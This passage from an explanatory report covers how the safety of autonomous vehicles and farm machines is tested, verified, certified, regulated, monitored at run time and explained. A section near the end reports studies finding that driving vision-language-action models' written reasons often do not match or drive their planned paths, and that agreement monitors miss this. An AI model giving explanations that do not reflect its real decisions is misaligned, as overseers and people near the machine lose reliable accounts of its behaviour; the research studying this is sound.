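If 3,000 trials produce no failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. The uncertainty wrapper for traffic signs used the same kind of reasoning at 99.9 per cent confidence, which would require about 6,900 trials without failure to establish the same limit.

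Rare harms require very large amounts of testing. In the United States, road traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles. Showing that a self-driving fleet kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles of driving without a death. If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much higher standard. They start from one death per million hours of human driving and argue that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, or one per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take three times that distance. The factor of a thousand is their assumption about public attitudes, and US regulators have already accepted driverless taxis on far less evidence.

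The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. A company can collect miles on empty roads that are easier than those the cars will later drive. Cars with identical software can also share an error, so a thousand cars meeting the same unlit traffic lights in one evening provide much less evidence than the same mileage from independent trials.

Developers can simulate many miles of driving quickly, but someone has to show that the simulator is accurate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may accurately predict the accident rate of one driving policy but not that of the next. If the new policy occasionally makes an odd move that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not reproduce that confusion, because the old policy never caused it.

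#### A shortcut for sensing

For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a method that needs only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. At least two independent subsystems have to detect every object, and engineers test each subsystem separately. If neither fails in 100,000 hours, each has a failure rate of at most about 3 in 100,000 per hour. If their failures are independent, the two fail together at most about once in a billion hours (0.00003² = 9 × 10^−10).

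The saving depends almost entirely on the failures being independent. If their correlation is 0.01, the joint rate rises to about 3 in 10 million per hour, roughly 300 times the target. The camera and LiDAR detectors in the earlier driving study had a correlation of about 0.16 for nearby objects.

#### What an update does to the evidence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that after changing one line of the planning software, developers must start counting miles from zero again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Waymo's August 2025 release, which led to the school-bus errors, supports their argument.

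At Waymo's mid-2025 pace of 2 million miles a week, driving 300 million miles would take almost three years. If the company releases new software every month, each version drives fewer than 9 million miles before it is replaced. Even if no one dies during those miles, they show only that the version causes fewer than one death per 2.9 million miles.

Most updates probably don't require engineers to discard all their earlier evidence. A new screen layout is unlikely to affect braking, and engineers can replay old recordings to look for changes in behaviour. But to decide how much of the old evidence still counts, they have to work out what the update could affect, and the school bus example shows how easily they get this wrong.

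The field is in a much worse position. With 48 new combinations of software versions a year, each one lasts about 7.6 days, or 76 working hours at ten hours a day. If a combination runs for those 76 hours without failing, that shows only that it fails less than once in 25 hours. Other farms with the same machines and versions could contribute data, but there would be few of them.

By contrast, the speed limit needs no new test miles after a policy update, because its proof holds for any policy. The engineers only have to confirm that the update did not change the program that enforces the limit.

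### Proving properties of a neural network

*Formal verification* of a neural network proves a statement about every input in a given range instead of testing a sample. Many tools do this by calculating upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x* − *y* and replaces negative results with zero. If *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.5 and 0.9, then 2*x* − *y* lies between −0.1 and 0.7, so the output lies between 0 and 0.7. If a tractor accelerates only when this output exceeds 0.8, the bounds prove that it will not accelerate for any input in these ranges.

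With many layers, these ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. The tool then splits the problem, for example into the case where a neuron is on and the case where it is off, and tries again. It stops when it has proved the statement, found an input that violates it, or run out of time.

The best-known success involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It is a version of the successor to TCAS, the system involved in the Überlingen accident. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University studied a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 on-off neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved some statements about which advice the networks could give when the other aircraft was in a certain region, and found inputs that violated other such statements.

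Tools can now handle much larger networks. By 2025, the field's annual competition had included image networks and small transformers in its benchmarks, and one of the networks, VGG-16, has about 138 million parameters. For such networks, the tools usually prove only *local robustness*, which means that the network's label for one particular picture stays the same when the pixel values change by no more than a tiny amount.

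Local robustness is a poor measure of safety on the field. If the kneeling worker leans five centimetres to the left, many pixels change by far more than the permitted amount, so the proof no longer applies. The proof also covers only images close to the ones engineers chose. SafeTRANS adds that robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over to another, and that these properties mostly ignore how serious a wrong label would be. For example, they usually treat mistaking a worker for a crate the same as mistaking a crate for a barrel.

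The ACAS Xu networks were easier to specify because their inputs already had a meaning. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is more than 15 kilometres away" as a condition on one number. Nobody has a comparable condition for identifying a kneeling worker in a picture, and making the tools faster will not solve that problem.

Verification is most useful for a learned planner that receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Engineers could prove that such a planner brakes whenever the list contains a person within five metres. After retraining the planner, they can rerun the proof overnight, which is much faster than driving another 300 million miles.

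### Putting the evidence together

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property, such as being acceptably safe for a given use in a given place. Many regulators require one, according to guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network.

For the tractor, the top claim might be that it does not injure anyone on this field. Engineers would support it with narrower claims that the tractor stays inside its domain, detects people within 15 metres, keeps a safe distance from what it detects, and stops when its brakes degrade. Each claim needs its own evidence from a proof, a test or a calculation. Writing this down makes the assumptions visible, so that critics can question them, for example by asking who checked the soil conditions.

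The argument can look more solid than it is. If it depends on 20 independent claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 82 per cent.

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) distinguishes kinds of uncertainty that weaken such arguments. *Specification uncertainty* means people have not fully defined safe behaviour, as with the valve that opens beside a kneeling worker. *Technical uncertainty* means a component may perform unpredictably, like the detector in low sun. *Assurance uncertainty* is doubt about whether the argument itself is complete, whether its evidence is good enough, and whether it remains valid as the system and its surroundings change.

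All three are worse for a dynamic system of systems, which gives critics a serious objection to assurance cases for such systems. The argument would have to cover untested interactions between members whose versions change every week, and some members may join after the argument is finished. Kabir and Papadopoulos conclude that such systems cannot be fully certified before operation because their possible configurations are endless. They also note that most standards and research assume a hierarchy, which these systems lack.

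Existing guidance does little to fill the gap. The Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives apply to a "platform", which the club describes as typically a single vehicle and not a swarm of cooperating ones. The club also says its objectives are based more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use".

The objection applies most strongly to claims about how the whole group behaves, for example that the field gets weeded or that the machines never block each other. It applies less strongly to limits that each member observes regardless of the others. If every machine stays below 3 metres a second and stops when it loses its position, those claims still hold when a new harvester joins at two o'clock. An assurance case for the field could rest mainly on such limits and include few claims about the work itself.

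Burton and McDermid would also restrict what designers build. They consider only learned components with specific tasks in a well-defined context, and leave out end-to-end learning. They think systems that change their own goals should not perform safety-related tasks in open surroundings. Such restrictions would make the argument easier to write, but would exclude driving models that companies are already developing.

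### What standards ask

The older standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. A car that meets it can still crash without any such fault if its software makes a bad decision. ISO 21448 covers this case. Engineers following it look for *triggering conditions*, situations that reveal a weakness in the design, and address each one by changing the design or restricting where the car may operate.

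Some triggering conditions will remain unknown. The maker has to argue that these are unlikely enough to occur, but Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. The standard therefore allows for the fact that nobody can state all behaviour in advance, and the maker and the regulator have to decide how much may remain unknown.

Newer documents address AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from the same year, covers AI in safety functions more generally, but it is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements.

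International vehicle rules also describe acceptable outcomes instead of individual actions. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its aim is similar to that of RSS, but it doesn't provide a formula. The UN's vehicle forum has since moved towards broader rules for automated driving that combine a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer, tests, and reports from vehicles in service.

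### What European law asks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It does not require a maker to predict every action of an autonomous machine. Its main demands on such machines are closer to an envelope:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- A mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles near it, or both if the risks require it.
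- Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely, and it must not operate when this supervisory function is inactive.
- The instructions must describe where the machine is meant to travel and work, which amounts to part of an operational design domain.

The maker also has to assess hazards from the machine's "self-evolving behaviour", but only those that are foreseeable as an intended development when the machine goes on sale. Where relevant, the machine has to tell its operators in a comprehensible way "what it is going to do and why". For a robot with a learned policy, explaining why it will do something is much harder than reporting what it will do. Under a general clause, if the state of the art does not allow makers to meet an objective, they must come as close as possible.

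Machine-learned safety functions with self-evolving behaviour need an assessment by an outside body. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a detector that was trained at the factory and no longer changes; read literally, it might not. A separately sold device for detecting people would still fall into another listed category, which has a less strict assessment procedure.

#### The AI Act and machinery

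The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. These were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The Commission now has to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead.

| Date | What begins to apply |
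|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Its high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery |

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection in limbo for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. "Limbo" somewhat overstates the gap. EUROGIP, the French occupational-risk organisation, notes that the Machinery Regulation's essential requirements still apply in full, although there are no harmonised standards for AI under it yet. In the meantime, makers can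 use the standards written for the AI Act.

Ståhl and Romani's concern about the definition of a safety component is more persuasive. Under the Digital Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or convenience do not count. A detector that keeps a robot away from people might therefore escape the stricter rules if its provider describes it as a navigation aid.

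#### Who answers for the whole field

The machines in the field fall under different laws. The Machinery Regulation covers the weeding robots and the towed sprayer but not tractors covered by European type approval, and aviation law governs much of the drone. Lawmakers also have to apply the AI Act's requirements to tractors and cars through separate vehicle legislation. No single assessment covers the four machines operating together.

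The Machinery Regulation treats a group of machines as one piece of machinery only when they are arranged and controlled to "function as an integral whole" for the same purpose. The group's manufacturer then has to assess the risks of their interaction. A production cell with three robots and one controller fits this description well, but four machines that only announce their positions and avoid each other probably do not.

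Someone who builds machinery for their own use can legally count as its manufacturer. A farmer who installs software that schedules all the machines might therefore become the legal manufacturer of the assembly, and have to assess how learned rules that the original makers cannot read interact. A farmer who leaves the machines uncoordinated probably avoids this duty, although the workers may be no safer.

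Each maker remains responsible for its own product, including foreseeable misuse. The farmer, as an employer, also has to assess the risks to the two people mending the pipe. Doing that properly requires knowing how the four machines behave together, and none of their makers has enough information to tell the farmer.

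## How behaviour is checked and explained during and after operation

The farmer cannot predict how the four machines will behave around the two people mending the pipe. Once the machines are running, some of the missing facts become available. The tractor can measure how wet the soil is, and the weeding robot can report whether its lens is clean. Engineers can use these facts to limit what the machines do next and to explain afterwards what they did.

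### Assessing risk while the machine runs

*Dynamic risk management* moves part of the safety assessment from design time to run time. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, describe it as a loop. On the tractor, it would work like this:

1. *Monitor*: the software collects data about the surroundings, the tractor's own condition and the machines it works with.
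2. *Assess the risk*: it estimates what harm could follow in this situation if the tractor carries out its plan.
3. *Assess the capabilities*: it checks what the tractor and its partners can do at the moment, for example how quickly the tractor can stop.
4. *Adapt*: it compares the two results, changes a setting such as the top speed, and starts again.

The main benefit is better performance. The tractor needed a gap of 3.6 metres behind the borrowed harvester on dry soil and 6.6 metres on wet soil. A maker who has to fix one value at design time would choose 6.6 metres for all conditions. A tractor that measures the soil can shorten the gap to 3.6 metres when the soil is dry. Schneider and colleagues propose adjusting the settings of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in this way.

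This flexibility makes the tractor harder to predict, because the gap changes from hour to hour with the soil, brakes and other machines, and people can't memorise it as they could a fixed one. A faulty moisture sensor could also make the tractor follow at 3.6 metres on wet soil, which the fixed gap would have prevented.

Fixed limits can be dangerous too. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues give the example of a jet engine in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*. In normal flight, the engine's controller keeps a margin of 6.6 per cent from surge, an instability that can destroy the engine. If the aircraft is about to collide with something, the pilot needs all the thrust available, and a margin of 1 per cent becomes acceptable. Their framework still needs a list of hazards that is meant to be complete. It covers what they call "unexpected" conditions,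 which engineers have considered but do not expect, and excludes unknown ones.

How the software estimates risk depends on the hazard. Rollovers are among the main causes of fatal workplace accidents in farming, and *Instrumentation and field tests to evaluate a rollover risk estimator* (2026) describes software that estimates this risk in real time for farm machinery with moving implements. The risk of colliding with people is harder to estimate because it depends on what the people do. Schneider and colleagues describe one method that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability on each link, to account for weather, lighting and how road users affect each other.

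*LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a monitor for people working beside robots, sorts each situation into one of four levels (safe, warning, danger or emergency) and selects a matching action. It is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. Such a proof covers the step from the recorded situation to the action, but not whether the sensors recorded the situation correctly.

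Schneider and colleagues expect some risk estimates to come from AI, but they want safety to depend on a simple conventional layer behind it. A learned estimator could then slow a tractor early, and a short conventional program would still stop it if the estimator failed.

### Certificates with conditions

The tractor's capabilities can depend on a robot from another maker, about which the tractor's maker knows very little. A *Conditional Safety Certificate* (ConSert) lets the two machines exchange what they need to know without revealing how they work inside. It has four parts:

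- *Guarantees*: what the machine promises to other machines.
- *Demands*: what it needs other machines to guarantee.
- *Run-time evidence*: facts it checks itself, such as whether its brakes passed their last test.
- *Logic*: AND and OR conditions that determine which guarantees currently hold.

*Digital Dependability Identities* (2021) explains that safety experts or an authorised body issue a ConSert after checking the safety argument by hand, as they would for an ordinary certificate. But the machine carries the ConSert in a form that software can evaluate. ConSerts are a first, limited version of the broader *Digital Dependability Identity*, a machine-readable file that holds a component's safety requirements, the argument that it meets them, and the evidence, much like a portable assurance case.

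#### The tractor and the weeding robot

Suppose the bean plants block the tractor's view of the strip beside the lane, but a weeding robot there can watch it. The robot can guarantee that nobody will reach the lane for a certain time, and the tractor can drive at any speed that lets it stop within that time. The pattern comes from a factory example in Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction to ConSerts, where a laser scanner gives a robot arm the same kind of guarantee. The figures for the field are invented.

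If the robot sees nobody in a strip *S* metres wide, the time it can guarantee is

*t* = (*S* − *m*) / 1.6 − *r*

Here *m* is an allowance for measurement errors and outstretched arms, 1.6 metres a second is the walking speed used in the factory example, and *r* is the time the robot needs to detect a person and report it. With *S* = 5, *m* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.45, the robot guarantees 2.3 seconds. If dirt on the lens reduces the strip to 3.4 metres, it guarantees 1.3 seconds.

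The tractor takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared on dry soil, or half that on wet soil. From 3 metres a second it needs 2 seconds to stop on dry soil and 3.5 on wet. From 1.5 metres a second it needs 1.25 and 2 seconds. If its certificate allows only these two speeds, the limits are:

| Robot's guarantee | Dry soil | Wet soil |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 seconds (clean lens) | 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
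| 1.3 seconds (dirty lens) | 1.5 m/s | Stop |
| None, or no message | Stop | Stop |

When the machines first connect, software checks whether they could ever work together. The robot has to offer the type of guarantee that the tractor requires, and its range of values has to cover the tractor's. Fraunhofer IESE calls this stage *composition time*. Afterwards, at *evaluation time*, each machine repeatedly checks which guarantees hold and sends them out. It takes a majority vote over its latest readings, so that one bad reading does not stop the work. The vote adds a delay, which *r* has to include. With ten readings a second and a vote over three, a real change can take an extra tenth of a second to register.

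The table partly explains the tractor's behaviour in advance. Before the season starts, the maker can tell the farm workers every speed limit that may apply and the reason for each, but not which limit will apply at a given time. This doesn't require anyone to interpret the tractor's learned policy, which can choose any speed below the limit.

#### What the certificates leave out

A guarantee is only as reliable as the sensing behind it. If the robot's detector misses a worker kneeling in the strip, the robot still reports 2.3 seconds and the tractor drives past at full speed, even though both machines comply with their certificates. The factory example avoids much of this problem because its laser scanner responds to any object in its zone and does not have to recognise a person. The AND and OR conditions also cannot represent uncertainty, since they treat each guarantee as either holding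 or not. Schneider and colleagues suggest that later versions could calculate with probabilities.

They also warn that combining safe systems does not guarantee a safe whole, because each system has information only about its own function. They propose putting one system in charge while the machines work together. In their farming example, a round baler takes control of a tractor's speed and steering, and the baler's application becomes responsible for both machines. Its maker then has to consider hazards in both, such as unwanted acceleration or, in EMC2's *System Qualification*, unrequested hydraulic flow.

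Under the four types of system of systems, this turns a collaborative system into a directed one for an afternoon. Four machines that only avoid each other have no such leader. The chain of guarantees also must not be circular, so the robot cannot rely on a guarantee from the tractor that the tractor derives from the robot. The loop that kept strip 4 full of thistles would not appear in the certificates, because it ran through the soil.

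### Trials and slow adoption

Several partners in the European project SESAME tried ConSerts on search-and-rescue drones, partly in the field and partly in simulation. *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes how each drone's certificate combines the accuracy of its navigation with the estimated reliability of its battery, rotors and radio. Depending on the result, the drone continues (and perhaps takes over work from others), holds its position, returns to base or makes an emergency landing. A certificate for the whole mission determines whether the remaining drones can finish the search.

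Nikolaou and colleagues report 91 per cent availability and 99.8 per cent accuracy for the search algorithm. Neither figure measures how often the certificates produced the right decision. The drones also ran on one platform that the project had developed, so the trial provides little evidence about machines from competing makers that work together for the first time.

The monitor needs little computing power. Fraunhofer IESE ran it on a 64-megahertz chip with 256 kilobytes of memory. The generated program has about ten lines of code for each element of the certificate, few enough for people to review. The institute had already been working on ConSerts for over ten years when Schneider and colleagues wrote.

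They see the lack of shared data formats and protocols as a significant obstacle. "Nobody in the strip" has to mean the same thing for the robot and the tractor, with the same units and the same strip edges. The farm machinery industry is relatively well prepared because it has guidelines on how a tractor and an implement connect, but the baler's maker cannot learn from them how safe the tractor's functions are. Each maker also has to do extra engineering, including a safety argument for every variant of every guarantee.

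Safety standards are a further problem because they were written for closed systems with little automation. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) notes that certification would have to accept evidence gathered during operation before such monitoring could count towards it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still finds existing standards poorly suited to systems that learn and adapt. Makers probably also have a commercial reason to wait, since the robot's maker would take on responsibility for a guarantee that mainly lets someone else's tractor go faster.

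ConSerts also cover only variants that engineers have foreseen. A harvester without a certificate can give no guarantees, so the tractor has to treat it as an unknown object. *DEIS* (2021) describes more ambitious steps, in which machines would run their own tests during operation, change those tests, and finally revise their own hazard analysis. It calls the last step "hardly conceivable" at present.

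### Systems that explain themselves

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) defines *self-explainability* as a system's ability to produce explanations of its behaviour at run time. An explanation has to state what the system did, at least one reason, and the features of the situation that led to it. For example, if the tractor stops in the middle of the lane, the system could tell the farmer, "The tractor stopped because, on wet soil, the robot's warning would have come too late." "Stopped" would only report what happened, and "wet soil, dirty lens" would only list factors.

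Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, find no definition that works for all systems and propose one centred on the recipient. They define an explanation as information that helps a member of a particular group understand something, in a given context and for a given purpose. They conclude that the definition should also require the explanation to be correct. One system can explain another, so a computer in the farmhouse could explain the tractor's behaviour.

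A common design, MAB-EX, is named after its four steps: monitor, analyse, build and explain. For the stopped tractor, they would be:

1. *Monitor*: the software records the stop, the soil moisture and the robot's messages.
2. *Analyse*: it recognises that the stop needs explaining, because the lane looks clear, and finds the factors that mattered.
3. *Build*: it uses a model of causes and effects to connect the dirty lens to the shorter guarantee, and the shorter guarantee to the stop.
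4. *Explain*: it sends the farmer a sentence, the maintenance engineer the measured values, and the other machines a coded message.

The timing of an explanation depends on who needs it. A *real-time* explanation appears while the tractor is slowing down. A *post-action* explanation follows soon afterwards, perhaps when the farmer looks at the tablet. A *forensic* explanation comes from a longer analysis of a complicated failure, as when human investigators studied the Warsaw and Überlingen accidents.

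Working examples of self-explainable systems are rare. Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries and found 507 publications from after 2000. They kept 154 after reading titles and abstracts, and 105 after reading the full texts. Only 24 of the 105 met their definition of self-explainability, and 11 of those were concepts or theories.

The researchers devised a scale to compare the approaches, from 0, where a system explains nothing, to 5, where it can explain everything it has done, will do or might have done. None of the 13 approaches that had been at least partly implemented exceeded level 2. Eight were at level 1, where an explanation is available but the system does not recognise when somebody needs it. The five at level 2 involved a smart home, a model car, a driving simulator, an aircraft assembly line and the detection of camouflaged objects. Only level 5 includes explaining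 future behaviour, although the Machinery Regulation will require some machines to tell their operators what they are going to do and why.

The count depends partly on the search terms. Beyer and colleagues searched for words such as "self-explanation" and "self-diagnosis", so they probably missed many driving models that write reasons but aren't described in those terms. More troublingly, they found that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanations and that none of the self-explainable approaches had been tested for robustness, for example by checking whether the explanation stays the same when the input hardly changes. A system can therefore reach level 2 without anyone knowing whether its explanations are true.

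### Whether the explanation is the real cause

When a ConSert stops the tractor, the software can easily give a correct explanation because it can find the cause of the limit in the written conditions. A learned policy has no such conditions, so the explanation must come from another source.

*Post-hoc* methods examine a finished model from outside. LIME makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to how the output responds. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input features using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each feature adds over every possible order of introducing the features. Beyer and colleagues excluded approaches based on either method because a ranking of features is not in itself an explanation.

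A small calculation shows why. Suppose that one tractor stops only if the soil is wet *and* the lens is dirty, and another stops if *either* is true. Both conditions hold, and both tractors stop. With dry soil and a clean lens as the baseline, the credit is:

| Rule | Wet soil if added first | Wet soil if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions needed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

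The dirty lens also gets 0.5 in both cases, so the explanations for the two tractors are identical. If somebody cleans the lens, the first tractor drives on and the second stays where it is. The numbers are correct for the stop that happened, but the farmer cannot use them to predict the next stop.

#### Testing the reasons that driving models write

Some driving models produce written reasons for their actions. In an earlier experiment with one traffic scene, Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same regardless of its text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models on hundreds of scenes. They replaced the decision in each model's text with another, such as "nudge left" with "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused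 by rewording alone. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

They also checked whether each model's unedited path ended on the side that its text had named.

| Model | Average shift after a changed decision | Average shift with blank cameras | Paths ending on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | None | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
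| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

The ORION figures come from a different dataset, on which AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases.

AutoVLA's text usually describes the path correctly, yet changing the text hardly changes the path. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), such results may occur because some models derive both the text and the path from the same visual features, so the two agree without one causing the other. Someone who only compared AutoVLA's text with its driving would wrongly conclude that the text explains the driving.

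Alpamayo-1.5 had extra training by reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-R1 lacked. Its path responds more strongly to changes in the meaning of the text, but it ends on the stated side less than half the time, which is no more often than with Alpamayo-R1. The test may be unfair to short manoeuvres, because a car that nudges left around an obstacle may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path.

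Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because even the largest effect of changing the reasoning text was only 19 per cent as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, though. On average, changing the decision in the text moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 metres more than merely rewording it did, which could matter a great deal to someone beside the lane. The experiment shows that these texts have some effect, but it also gives strong evidence that a reader cannot rely on them.

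In another test, the researchers edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, then ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the reasoning did respond to the scene. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre that the new text described.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful, though so far only modestly. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a model's performance from reasoning that reflects how it decides. Their training method raised faithfulness by 4 per cent over the best existing alignment method and by 18 per cent over training on path errors.

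*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead checks during the drive whether the text and the path agree. This is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a truck ahead, while the path is a list of coordinates. Such a monitor could detect when the text describes a move to the left but the path goes right. It would pass most of AutoVLA's explanations, because it checks only for agreement and cannot detect whether the text influenced the path.

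### What a true explanation still leaves open

Even a correct explanation of one event may not predict the next. Waymo found and corrected a cause of its school-bus errors, but more incidents followed. On the field, investigators might establish that the detector missed a worker because a low sun lit up a bright jacket. That finding would be useful, but they still would not know how the detector would respond to a blue jacket at noon.

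Explaining what each member did also does not explain what the whole system did. In strip 4, a correct explanation of either the robots' actions or the irrigation system's actions would not reveal the loop that kept the thistles growing. During the San Francisco blackout, a car could at best have reported that it was waiting for an answer, but it was waiting because of the queue at the company.

Beyer and colleagues reviewed a theoretical proposal that treats an explanation as an update to the recipient's knowledge, where the recipient can be another machine. A computer on the farm could collect these explanations from all four makers' machines and look for loops. Beyer and colleagues recommend research on explanations between systems and on a standard way to exchange them. The owners would still have to agree to share the data.

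### Limits and records instead of prediction

Many people near the machines may not need a prediction, such as the tractor's steering angle at 10.40. For a worker choosing where to kneel, it is more useful to know that the tractor never exceeds 1.5 metres a second on wet soil and halts if the robot stops transmitting. Updates to the learned policy do not change limits like these.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies a similar idea to error rates. Engineers certify an upper bound on a model's failure rate within a stated range of conditions. If the machine leaves that range during operation, a monitor starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling over and stopping. Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence would take about 2 × 10^18 error-free samples using Hoeffding's inequality, the framework's formula. A formula specifically for error-free tests would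 reduce this to about 4.6 billion, still far more than a farm could collect.

Investigators need good records more than a fluent explanation. If the tractor stores its sensor data, software version and the guarantees it received, engineers can rerun the same detector on the same picture. They can then dim the sunlight in the picture or change the colour of the jacket and see whether the detector finds the worker, much as Manalu and colleagues removed objects from traffic scenes. This tests possible causes directly, without requiring engineers to interpret the network's internal workings. In Ståhl and Romani's example, a forklift's emergency brake failed to recognise a colleague, and the forklift had no record that would have allowed such a test.

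When an accident involves several machines, their clocks have to agree for their records to be compared accurately. If a tractor's clock and a robot's differ by half a second, a tractor moving at 3 metres a second appears 1.5 metres from where it was, which is enough to change which machine seems to have had time to react. Someone must also have the right to collect the records from all the manufacturers.

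Limits and records do not replace prediction for everyone. The farmer still cannot use them to work out whether the field will be weeded by noon. A limit does not protect a worker whom no sensor detects, and a record helps only after something has gone wrong. Stopping can itself cause harm, as it did when the stranded taxis in San Francisco blocked junctions. A tractor that stops whenever the robot stops sending signals may block the only track an ambulance can use to reach the field.
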